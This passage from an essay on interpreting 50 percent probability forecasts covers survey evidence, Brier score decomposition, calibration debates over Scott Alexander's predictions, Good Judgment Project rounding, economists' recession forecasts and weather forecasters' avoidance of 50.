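The studies found similar results for answers of 50. About two thirds of the people who said 50 about survival were unsure, and in the dementia survey 72 percent of those who said 50 (leaving out two unclassified people) did not call it exact. But neither did about 66 percent of the people who gave another number above 0. The Health and Retirement Study's usual follow-up leaves out people who give those other numbers, so it can't show how similar they are to people who say 50.

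This doesn't explain why Bruine de Bruin and Carman, who did ask everyone, found more guessing among the 50s. The wording of the questions probably matters. Their respondents could say that they did not know the chances. In the dementia survey, people had to say whether their number was exact or rounded, and both answers imply that they had an estimate. Someone who meant "it's fifty-fifty, who knows?" might well answer "exact", since fifty-fifty is what they meant. The interviewer would then move on without offering a range, and the researchers would count the person as having a precise belief.

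The share of people who lack a precise belief could be much higher if some who call their answer of 50 percent exact have no estimate. Of the 233 people who said 50 percent about dementia, 65 called it exact and 111 gave a range. If none of the 65 had an estimate, 176 of the 233, or 76 percent, lacked a precise belief. That is an upper limit, because some of the 65 surely did firmly believe 50 percent, but nobody asked them what they meant.

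A range is also a poor way to report having no idea. Someone with no idea would naturally answer 0 to 100, yet fewer than 2 percent gave that range. Thinking of limits takes some effort, and people in the top third on cognitive scores gave ranges nearly 7 points wider than people in the middle third. Wide ranges may therefore come partly from people who have thought about how much they don't know. Default 50s, by contrast, are more common among people with less education and weaker numeracy.

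A guess of 50 also stands out more on topics where other people can make reasonable estimates. Age and existing illnesses, for example, are a fair guide to a person's chance of surviving ten years. By contrast, when Giustinelli and colleagues ran their survey, they knew of no online tool that could tell people their own risk of dementia, though such tools existed for heart disease and breast cancer. Most respondents had little basis for whatever number they gave.

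On some topics, people seldom fall back on 50. *Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference* examines Dutch wage workers' expectations of their retirement income as a share of their earnings. It finds substantial rounding but few focal answers, possibly because many of these workers had at least a rough idea of their pension.

Researchers could settle the disagreement by asking everyone for a probability on the same topic and then randomly assigning each person one of two follow-up questions. Some people would say whether they had an estimate, and others would say whether their number was exact or rounded. If 50s looked worse than other answers only with the first question, the wording would explain most of the conflict. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that most 50s from the general public are guesses or very vague beliefs, but that a 30 or 40 on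 an unfamiliar subject may be no better.

### Testing one person's 50

Survey methods can estimate what share of a population is guessing, but often we want to know about one forecaster. Suppose an engineer says there is a 50 percent chance that a new bridge will open by the end of June. A few more questions can show whether the engineer estimated that number or guessed.

One check is to ask the engineer for the chance that the bridge will still be closed on 1 July. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, so if the engineer first said 50 and now says 70, something is wrong. But a second answer of 50 is little evidence of a considered estimate, because someone who says 50 to everything also passes. The check is much better at catching careless answers of 20 or 80 than default 50s.

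Splitting the possibilities more finely works better, as long as the original outcome doesn't take up half the categories. The engineer could divide 100 percent among four outcomes: the bridge opens by June, between July and September, between October and December, or later than that (including never). A person with a considered estimate of 50 might answer 50, 20, 10 and 20. A person who starts from an even split will drift towards 25 for each, which halves their stated chance of opening by June. If two of the four categories covered periods before the end of June, an answer of 25 for each would still add up to 50 for opening by June, so it would look the same as a considered estimate.

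Researchers can also compare a person's answers for nearby thresholds. The engineer's chance of the bridge opening by the end of March should be lower than 50, and the chance for the end of December should be higher. Answering 50 for all three dates would mean the bridge had no chance of opening between April and December. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, 120 of the 1,125 people who answered all four questions about the mutual fund gave the same probability for every threshold, even though the highest was at least $300 above the lowest.

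This test is easier to pass when the questions are asked together. Anyone who hears March, June and December in a row can see that the numbers should rise, and can make up 30, 50 and 70 on the spot. It helps to ask about the other dates either first or later.

The most demanding question is what evidence would change the forecast, and by how much. Suppose the engineer says that everything depends on a safety inspection in May. The bridge has a 60 percent chance of passing, which would raise the chance of a June opening to 70 percent, while failing would lower it to 20 percent. We can check these numbers against the original forecast:

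0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50.

If the engineer had said 80 percent after a pass and 40 percent after a failure, the weighted average would be 64, so either the 50 or one of the other numbers would need to change. Few people do this sum in their heads, so a mismatch of a few points is no cause for suspicion, but a large one suggests the original 50 did not come from thinking about the inspection.

An engineer who can't think of anything that would change a 50 percent forecast may have guessed. But someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times could also correctly say that no single new toss would change their estimate of 50 percent. The test is whether the person can explain why the number should stay the same.

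## What calibration and scores show about 50 percent forecasts

If the engineer has made a hundred earlier forecasts, we can also compare them with what happened, usually by checking calibration or calculating a score. Both methods work less well for 50 percent forecasts, because about half of these can come true even if the forecaster knows nothing.

### The Brier score and its parts

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now the most common score for probability forecasts. To calculate a Brier score, we subtract each stated probability from the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), square the results, and average them. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, while a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

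The average doesn't show what a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, split it into three parts, now usually called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain the method and extend it to forecasts on mixed subjects. We first group the forecasts by stated probability. If group k contains nₖ of the N forecasts, all stating the probability fₖ, and a share oₖ of them come true, while the share for all forecasts together is o, then

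Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

Reliability, the first term, measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. A lower value is better, despite the term's name, and perfect calibration gives 0. Resolution, the second term, is large when some groups of events happen much more often than others. We subtract it, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty, the last term, depends only on the events and equals the score of someone who always states the overall share, o.

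Suppose a forecaster says 50 percent on 100 questions, and 35 of the events happen. Reliability is (0.50 − 0.35)², or 0.0225. Resolution is 0, because there is only one group. Uncertainty is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. The score is therefore

0.0225 − 0 + 0.2275 = 0.25.

The table compares this forecaster with two others who answer the same questions. One says 35 percent every time. The other says 20 percent on 70 questions, 14 of which turn out yes, and 70 percent on the remaining 30, 21 of which turn out yes.

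| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 every time | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| 35 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 20 or 70 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.2275 | 0.175 |

The person who says 35 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one event from another. Only the last forecaster has any resolution, and that resolution improves the score by more than twice as much as fixing the calibration did.

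Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Merkle and Hartman do this, so on their scale a 50 percent forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

### Why being right half the time proves little

If about half of someone's 50 percent forecasts come true, they seem to have done well. But a forecaster can guarantee this result, give or take some luck, by tossing a coin for each question and reversing the wording whenever it lands heads. "The bill will pass" becomes "the bill will not pass", and the forecast stays at 50 percent. If the bill's true chance of passing is p, the chance that the final statement comes true is

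0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5.

This holds for any value of p, so the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the bill, or even read the question.

In the example with 100 questions, random rewording would bring the number of true statements from 35 to about 50. Reliability would fall from 0.0225 to about 0 and uncertainty would rise from 0.2275 to about 0.25, so the Brier score would stay at 0.25. The forecaster would go from visibly miscalibrated to almost perfectly calibrated without having learned anything.

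Similar tricks work at other probabilities. Someone with 100 forecasts that each have a 90 percent chance of coming true could reverse 25 of them and label all 100 "70 percent". About 67.5 of the unchanged forecasts and 2.5 of the reversed ones would come true, for a total of 70. But the forecaster has to know that the original chance was 90 percent to choose how many to reverse, whereas reversing half to match a "50 percent" label works whatever the original chance was.

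Forecasts of 50 percent made from ignorance can be well calibrated even if nobody rewords the questions. Suppose a forecaster who has never followed local politics says 50 percent for each of 100 mayors seeking re-election. Half of the mayors are popular and have an 80 percent chance of winning, and the other half have a 20 percent chance. On average, 40 popular mayors and 10 unpopular ones will win, for a total of 50, which matches the forecast. Someone who could tell the two groups apart and forecast 80 or 20 percent accordingly would be just as well calibrated, but would have an average Brier score of 0.16 instead of 0.25 (lower is better), a difference due entirely to resolution.

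Real forecasts can also score well on calibration but poorly on resolution, or the reverse. Merkle and Hartman compared four systems that forecast 76 questions in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The questions ranged from elections to disease outbreaks and had no common "yes" side, so the researchers repeatedly put the possible answers in random order and averaged the results. They point out that this pulls the overall share of true statements towards one half when every question has two answers. A constant forecast of 50 percent would then look perfectly calibrated.

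The best-calibrated of the four systems had the worst resolution. It ranked third overall, with a score of 0.349, although ranking by calibration alone would have put it first. A system with slightly worse calibration but better resolution did better, scoring 0.320.

### The debate over Scott Alexander's predictions

For years, the blogger Scott Alexander published annual predictions and later graded them. He grouped the predictions by stated probability and counted how many in each group came true. He also reversed every prediction below 50 percent, so "10 percent that I travel abroad" became "90 percent that I don't". Each prediction then stated the outcome he thought more likely, except at 50 percent, where he rated neither outcome as more likely.

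Readers have often objected that 50 percent forecasts are meaningless. In the opening of his review of 2019, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) reproduces, Alexander asks them not to complain. He accepts the objection but wants to keep the forecasts because "there are some things I'm genuinely 50-50 unsure of."

The next two reviews mention that the debate comes back every year. *2020 Predictions* reports that 2 of Alexander's 50 percent predictions were right and 7 were wrong, and calls this a disaster. *Grading My 2021 Predictions* reports that 7 were right and 6 were wrong.

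The 2020 result depends heavily on wording. That year's 50 percent forecasts included "Trump is re-elected President" and "Fewer than 300,000 US coronavirus deaths", and both turned out false. If Alexander had instead written "Trump is not re-elected" and "at least 300,000 deaths", he would have had 4 right and 5 wrong with the same opinions, close to the half expected of 50 percent forecasts.

One suggestion is to count both every prediction and its negation. Each 50 percent forecast then produces one true statement and one false one, so exactly half are always right. This removes the arbitrary choice of wording, but then no result could show a problem with the 50 percent forecasts.

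Others would replace 50 with a number like 51, which forces the forecaster to choose a side. That works in principle, but it would take almost 20,000 forecasts to reliably tell a hit rate of 51 percent from one of 50 percent.

A more useful proposal is to write down the side that most people would consider less likely. Suppose ten candidates are running and a forecaster gives one of them a 50 percent chance. Someone who knew nothing about the race might say 10 percent, so the forecaster should write "she will win". If only one in ten of such predictions comes true, the forecaster has been believing in particular candidates for bad reasons. If half do, the forecaster knows something. But many predictions have no obvious starting point. One of Alexander's 50 percent predictions for 2020 was about eating at a particular restaurant more than at any other late in the year, and readers could hardly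 estimate the usual chance of that.

The critics are right about the 50 percent forecasts on Alexander's calibration chart, because Alexander chose the wording and had no rule for choosing between a statement and its negation. Some other 50 percent forecasts can be tested. The Brier score also avoids the problem, because it gives the same result for both wordings and counts a 50 in the average like any other forecast.

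### When a 50 can be tested

Calibration at 50 percent is informative when someone else has fixed the wording, or when the forecaster follows a rule for wording questions that doesn't depend on their opinion. Examples are a survey that asks everyone for the chance of living to 75 and a list on which every question asks whether the current state of affairs will change. Merkle and Hartman mention the second kind of wording as a partial solution for tournaments, though it doesn't suit questions about quantities such as share prices. If a forecaster gives 50 percent to many possible changes and only a quarter of them occur, the forecaster expects too much change.

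A good result is weak evidence, even with fixed wording. The ignorant forecaster of the mayoral elections would also get a good result, because the overall share of winners happened to be one half. A bad result is more informative, since it shows that the 50s were wrong as a group.

Readers can also test a 50 percent forecast against a base rate (how often similar events have happened) or against a crowd's forecasts. In April 2020, Alexander gave a 50 percent chance that a coronavirus vaccine would be approved and given to at least 10,000 people in a rich country by the end of the year. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop, so anyone relying on past experience would have given a much lower number, but the event happened that December.

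Suppose a crowd gives an event a 15 percent chance and you say 50, and lower scores are better. If the event happens, you score 0.25 and the crowd scores 0.7225. If it doesn't, you still score 0.25, but the crowd scores 0.0225. On average, you will do better than the crowd if the true chance is above 32.5 percent, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Over 40 such questions, the crowd's average score will be about 0.37 if 20 of the events happen and about 0.13 if 6 do. Asking whether each event will not happen turns the crowd's 15 percent into 85 percent but leaves all the scores unchanged.

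Each year Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, goes through Alexander's list and says which probabilities would be worth betting against. *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* argues that calibration is important but only "a small part of making good predictions." Alexander's review of 2021 reports a reader's comparison of the two bloggers with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. Mowshowitz scored better than Alexander, and the markets beat both. Mowshowitz had a slight advantage over Alexander because he had seen Alexander's numbers first.

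### How many forecasts are enough

Alexander's low score of 2 correct predictions out of 9 could be chance, since nine coin tosses give two heads or fewer about 9 percent of the time. Together, the two reviews contain 22 predictions at 50 percent, of which 9 were right. Someone whose 50 percent predictions come true half the time would get between 7 and 15 right about 95 percent of the time, so 9 is not unusual.

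It takes about 200 forecasts to tell a hit rate of 50 percent from one of 60 percent. We can calculate this by accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the true rate is 50, and asking for an 80 percent chance of noticing when it is 60:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194.

In this calculation, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, and 0.1 is the gap between the two rates. We would need about 260 forecasts for a 90 percent chance of detecting that gap. Alexander averages 11 a year, so even 194 would take almost 18 years.

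This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. *2020 Predictions* traces most of Alexander's mistakes that year to two errors, one of which was expecting coronavirus lockdowns to be much shorter than they were. When several forecasts rest on the same mistaken assumption, they tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. For example, if forecasts come in groups of five and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, we need 1.8 times as many forecasts, or about 350.

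Few people will make that many 50 percent forecasts. We can usually learn more from someone's whole record, including how often their 20 and 80 percent forecasts come true, than from their 50 percent forecasts alone.

### Tests where 50 means a guess

Psychologists have collected many more 50s in general-knowledge tests. A typical question asks which of two cities has more inhabitants. The participant picks a city, then states the chance that this answer is right, from 50 to 100 percent. The scale starts at 50 because anyone who thought their answer was probably wrong should switch to the other city. A 50 therefore means that the participant is guessing.

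If these people are guessing, about half of their answers should be right. Participants choose an answer before they rate it, so a different result can show that some knowledge influenced their choices. Suppose someone says 50 percent on 20 questions and gets 16 right. A person tossing a coin would do that well only about 6 times in 1,000, so this participant probably knows more than they realise. Perhaps one city's name was slightly more familiar, and they didn't think that was worth counting.

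In a 1982 review of calibration research, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips found that people are generally overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. On an easy test, people may therefore be right well over half the time even when they feel they are guessing and say 50 percent.

The hit rate can also fall below half if a test contains many trick questions. Rome is farther north than New York, for example, but many people would guess the opposite because Rome is warmer. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting showed that overconfidence largely disappeared when they drew pairs of German cities at random instead of using a selected set of questions. So if someone's 50 percent answers are right only 40 percent of the time, the choice of questions may be the cause.

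These results don't carry over easily to forecasts on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 isn't always the right answer for someone with no idea.

### Even odds of living to 75

The Health and Retirement Study provides a large set of 50 percent answers to a question with fixed wording and known outcomes. In 1992, interviewers asked participants to give their chance of living to 75 in multiples of ten percent. *Better Financial Security in Retirement?* (Abraham and Harris, 2014) compares the answers of people born between 1931 and 1934 with whether they reached that age. The table shows six of the eleven possible answers. The last column is calculated from the others.

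| Stated chance | People | Reached 75 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 218 | 49.2% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 110 | 68.9% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 702 | 75.1% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 168 | 78.4% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 434 | 80.1% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 664 | 78.2% | 0.22 |

Three quarters of the people who said 50 percent lived to age 75, so as a group they were much too pessimistic. This is visible because interviewers asked everyone for their chance of living to 75. If they had asked a random half of these people for their chance of dying before 75, and those people had still said 50 percent, about half of all the statements would have come true and the group would have looked perfectly calibrated.

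About 75 percent of the people who said 50 reached age 75, the same share as across all eleven answers. This doesn't show whether a 50 meant "I don't know" or was a considered estimate, because we would expect a similar rate in either case. People with no particular information about their own health should on average survive as often as everyone else. People giving considered estimates would also survive at about this rate if they were as pessimistic as those who answered 40 or 60, whose survival rates average about 74 percent. The rate for the 50s is based on 702 people and has a margin of error of at least 3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 74 percent from 75.

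The scores do show that using these 50 percent forecasts unchanged would be a mistake. An insurer who replaced each one with 75 percent would improve the average score for those people from 0.25 to about 0.19. People who said they were certain to reach age 75 also scored better than those who said 50 percent, although more than a fifth of them were wrong.

Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2017), in *Who Can Predict Their Own Demise?*, scored the same survey question for a larger group of 6,758 people aged 54 to 65 in 1992. Their average Brier score was 0.259, slightly but significantly worse than if everyone had said 50. Since 72.8 percent of them reached 75, saying 73 every time would have scored 0.198. Bago d'Uva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could have known the survival rate in 1992, so 0.198 is a rather demanding standard.

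Murphy's method splits the total score of 0.259 into reliability, uncertainty and resolution. The researchers put reliability at 0.064, and uncertainty was 0.198, so resolution must have been about 0.003. People's answers contained only a little information about their survival. If we picked at random one person who reached 75 and one who didn't, the survivor would have given the higher chance about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

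The 22 percent of people who said 50 each scored exactly 0.25. The average was higher, and so worse, because other people gave confident answers that turned out wrong, like the 0s in Abraham and Harris's table. Scores also varied with education. Women who hadn't finished high school averaged 0.323, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50, while women with college degrees averaged 0.176.

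A wrong 50 percent forecast can still be expensive if people act on it. Bago d'Uva and colleagues consider someone who can buy insurance against the expense of living past 75. Suppose the insurance costs $6,000 and prevents a loss of $10,000, so it is worth buying if the chance of living that long is above 60 percent. A person who believes the chance is 50 percent will refuse it, and if the chance is really 75 percent, the refusal costs $1,500 on average. At a price of $4,000, the same person would rightly buy the insurance. The researchers found that at most prices, people would do better to act on the overall survival rate than on their own stated chance. But someone whose 50 meant "I don't know" might not act on it at all.

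### Why 50 is a safe answer

The Brier score is strictly proper, so it rewards honest reports. Someone who believes an event has a chance p but reports f expects a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), the expected score for an honest report. The second term is the penalty added for reporting a probability other than p. For a report of 50 percent, it is (p − 0.5)².

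| Belief | Expected score if honest | Average cost of saying 50 | Score if honest and the event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but a 30 percent chance of scoring 0.49. Saying 50 percent guarantees a score of 0.25. An analyst whose manager remembers only the worst misses might accept an expected score 0.04 worse to rule out a 0.49. So might someone who has to make one important forecast in public and doesn't want to favor the wrong outcome.

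The safety of saying 50 matters less as forecasts accumulate. Over 100 independent events that each have a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who honestly says 70 scores worse than one who always says 50 only if more than 40 of the events fail to happen. The chance of that is about 1 percent, so a forecaster whose employer judges a long record has little reason to say 50 for safety.

Other people say 50 to save effort. Suppose an afternoon of research would show that an event's chance is either 20 or 80 percent, and both results seem equally likely beforehand. The research would improve the expected score from 0.25 to 0.16. A professional might think this worthwhile, but a survey respondent whom nobody will score has no such reason to do it.

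The Brier score does not penalise ignorance itself, since someone with the vague belief Beta(1,1) and someone with the firm belief Beta(50,50) both expect a score of 0.25 when they say 50 percent. Saying 50 percent worsens the expected score only for people who believe a different probability. Someone who thinks a risk is 5 percent but says "fifty-fifty" because the phrase comes to mind should expect a score 0.2025 worse than if they had said 5 percent.

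Some ways of judging forecasters make 50 percent an even safer answer. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post for the journal of the forecasting site Metaculus, proposes comparing forecasters' actual scores with the scores they should expect if their own probabilities were right. A forecaster who says 90 percent should expect an average of 0.09, so an actual average of 0.20 would suggest overconfidence. But someone who says 50 percent every time will always match the expected score of 0.25. The post acknowledges that a forecaster could do this without looking at the questions.

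How much a forecaster loses by saying 50 percent also depends on the scoring rule. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers describe a rule for cases where missing an event is three times as costly as a false alarm. Scores under this rule depend mostly on whether the forecast is above or below 25 percent. Forecasters who always say 50 percent get practically the same score as those who always say 85, so someone who believes 85 percent could say 50 and lose almost nothing, even though the rule is strictly proper.

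The logarithmic rule, another common choice, scores a forecast as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.69, while a 99 percent forecast that turns out wrong scores 4.6. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who answered the same 21 questions about world events. Most of them beat a constant 50 percent forecast on the Brier score, but only three did on the logarithmic rule. The volunteer who ranked third on the Brier score came last on the logarithmic rule because of a few extreme forecasts that were wrong.

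A tournament can remove the guaranteed score of a 50 percent forecast by subtracting the crowd's score from each forecaster's. If the crowd says 15 percent, a forecaster who says 50 finishes 0.4725 ahead of the crowd if the event happens and 0.2275 behind if it doesn't. Honest reporting is still the best strategy on average, as long as the forecaster can't influence the crowd's number. But a forecaster can now avoid all risk by copying the crowd.

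## How experts and tournament forecasters use 50 percent

Tournament forecasters and professionals have more reason than survey respondents to avoid a default 50, because someone will compare their numbers with what happens. Many also know how often similar events have happened before. Most days are dry and GDP seldom shrinks, so a meteorologist who gives rain a 50 percent chance, or an economist who gives a fall in GDP the same chance, thinks the event is more likely than usual.

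### Rounding the Good Judgment Project's forecasts

The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 of these forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed.

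The researchers tested how much information forecasters would lose by being vaguer. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a wider range and recalculated the Brier score (lower is better). Intelligence analysts sometimes write only "we judge", which implies that a statement is probably true. Using only that distinction divides the probability scale into two halves, so 60 percent and 95 percent both become 75 percent. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide it into thirds. Official lists of verbal terms divide it into seven ranges, equal in one version and unequal in another. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

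| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven unequal ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Rounding raised their scores by such large percentages partly because their original scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. With seven equal ranges, the forecast is rounded to 7.1 percent and the score rises to 0.0051, nearly thirteen times as high, although both scores are excellent. The median loss across questions is less sensitive to such cases. For superforecasters, it was 10 percent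 with seven equal ranges and 142 percent with two.

Using only two ranges especially hurts forecasts of 50 percent. A 50 lies on the boundary between the two ranges, so Friedman and colleagues moved it to 25 or 75 at random. This changes its score from 0.25, whatever happens, to either 0.0625 or 0.5625 with equal probability. The average is 0.3125, which is 25 percent worse. With three or seven ranges, a 50 is not moved.

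### Whether 48, 50 and 53 differ

Friedman and colleagues also measured the loss separately for each of the seven equal ranges. It was smallest in the middle one.

| Original forecast | Average loss, everyone | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 43 to 56 percent | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 29 to 42 or 57 to 71 percent | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 15 to 28 or 72 to 85 percent | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| 0 to 14 or 86 to 100 percent | 3.4% | 85.8% |

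Much of this pattern comes from the arithmetic of the Brier score, which small errors near 50 percent hardly affect. If an event's chance is 56 percent, a forecaster who says 50 raises the expected score from 0.2464 to 0.25, or by 1.5 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 7 makes the same six-point error but raises the expected score from 0.0099 to 0.0135, or by 36 percent.

The losses in the middle range are small but statistically reliable, so people who gave a number near 50 rather than exactly 50 tended to know something. About three quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of five, so most of those that moved to 50 were probably 45s and 55s, and the result doesn't show that a forecast of 48 means something different from one of 50.

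The tournament was also too small to settle the matter. By the standard that required about 200 forecasts to tell a hit rate of 60 percent from one of 50, it would take about 2,200 independent forecasts to tell 53 from 50, and about 4,900 to tell 48 from 50. The Good Judgment Project collected hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but they covered only 380 questions. Forecasts on the same question aren't independent, because a thousand people forecasting the same election are all scored against one outcome.

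For each forecaster, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal ranges that forecasts could be rounded to without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. With eleven ranges, the middle one runs from 45.5 to 54.5 percent, so 48, 50 and 53 all fall inside it. In the paper's simplest model, an otherwise average man who was not a superforecaster needed fewer than four ranges. These figures probably understate people's abilities, because a loss is harder to detect in a short record. People who answered more questions seemed to need more ranges.

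Weather forecasters have far more outcomes to learn from. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million American forecasts of rain or snow. One company, CustomWeather, gave its forecasts to the nearest percentage point. In most cases, rain was more frequent after a given forecast than after one a single point lower. So 48 and 50 percent can mean different things, but showing this takes a very large record. We have no good reason to treat one person's forecast of 48 percent for one election differently from a forecast of 50.

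### How often good forecasters say 50

Superforecasters can't have said 50 percent very often. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, and their average score was 0.093, so at most 37 percent of their forecasts could have been 50 percent, even if all the others were perfect. The true share must be much lower. On the median question, the superforecasters scored 0.032, which is the score for giving about 82 percent to the correct outcome.

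AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes another measure of accuracy, the share of days an estimate was on the correct side of 50 percent. The average was 75 percent, compared with 47 percent for chance, and superforecasters were almost always on the correct side. Most of these questions were evidently not toss-ups for someone willing to study them.

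Forecasters can often move off 50 percent by dividing a question into parts. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes how the best forecasters in the tournament worked. A review of the book on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's earlier blog, gives the example of a war between North and South Korea that kills more than 1,000 people. The two countries have about two serious incidents a year, almost none of which lead to war, and almost any war would kill that many people. If one incident in fifty led to war, the chance in a given year would be about 4 percent, whereas someone with no idea might call it fifty-fifty. The 1 in 50 is only a guess, but a forecaster would have to raise it to 1 in 3 or 4 to reach about 50 percent.

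The review also reports that poor forecasters tend to give broad answers such as 75 or 90 percent, while superforecasters give finer ones. Unusual numbers don't necessarily show skill, since a forecaster who changes every 50 to 47 will look more precise without knowing any more. Friedman and colleagues checked whether people who used multiples of ten less often could also distinguish more ranges of probability, and found no such relationship after adjusting for overall accuracy.

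People who often say 50 percent will usually have worse scores, since that forecast scores 0.25, which is worse than the average of every group in the tournament. But this doesn't show that they forecast badly, because some may have used 50 percent only for questions on which nobody could do better. A fair test would compare each 50 percent forecast with other people's forecasts for the same question on the same day.

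### Economists' recession probabilities

Professional economists round their probabilities about as much as other people do, but they rarely say 50. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, studied 127 participants in a quarterly American survey between 1981 and 2019. They estimated the chance that GDP would fall in the current quarter and each of the next four. At least 85 percent of their answers were multiples of five, and more than half were multiples of ten. The table shows how often they gave some of these answers.

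| Stated chance that GDP will fall | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.2% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 15.6% |
| 40% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 45% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 55% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Answers of 50 are more common than answers of 45 or 55, as we would expect from people who round to tens, but slightly less common than answers of 40. In the Health and Retirement Study, by contrast, a third of respondents answered 50 when asked about the stock market.

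The economists also say 50 about as often for a year ahead as for the current quarter, though they surely know less about the economy a year ahead. At the longer horizon, they say 0 much less often and 20 much more often. When they have little specific information, they seem to fall back on how often GDP shrinks rather than on 50 percent.

The survey also offers a way to check an economist's 50, because most participants forecast the growth rate as well. Suppose an economist's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. Then

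chance of a fall = Φ(−growth forecast/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A growth forecast of 0 gives a chance of 50 percent. With a forecast of 2 percent and a σ of 2 points, the chance is only 16 percent. An economist who forecasts healthy growth and also says 50 percent has probably not connected the two answers.

Clements used the past relationship between economists' growth forecasts and their stated probabilities to predict each economist's probability from their latest growth forecast. In forecasts for the current quarter, the predicted probabilities were more accurate than the stated ones for 27 of the 36 economists with the longest records. So even professionals often fail to use everything they know when they state a probability.

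Economists who rounded more were also less accurate. In Clements's simulations, rounding itself usually worsened the score by less than half a percent, so weaker forecasters seem to round more. They may have less detailed knowledge to report, in which case a round number fairly reflects what they know.

It is less clear whether economists round to show that they are uncertain. They also gave probabilities for different ranges of annual growth, which Clements used to measure each person's uncertainty. The more uncertain economists were not generally more likely to round to tens. But in a second model, which assumed that some forecasters round and others don't, those who round had a wider spread of beliefs. A round number from an economist is therefore weak evidence of uncertainty.

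### Weather forecasts that avoid 50

A forecaster can also avoid 50 percent because it looks like ignorance. In *The Signal and the Noise*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012), Nate Silver writes that commercial weather forecasters rarely give exactly a 50 percent chance of rain because customers might find it "wishy-washy". Instead, he writes, they flip a coin and move to 60 or 40.

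The Weather Channel forecast a 50 percent chance of precipitation much less often than 40 or 60 percent. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations from the television network's website. The forecasts were all multiples of ten. There were 12,690 forecasts of 40 percent and 11,535 of 60 percent, but only 3,397 of 50 percent.

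| Days ahead | 40 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 799 | 909 | 602 |
| 1 | 907 | 833 | 877 |
| 3 | 1,486 | 231 | 720 |
| 7 | 1,266 | 63 | 564 |
| 8 | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 |
| 9 | 1,348 | 105 | 2,306 |

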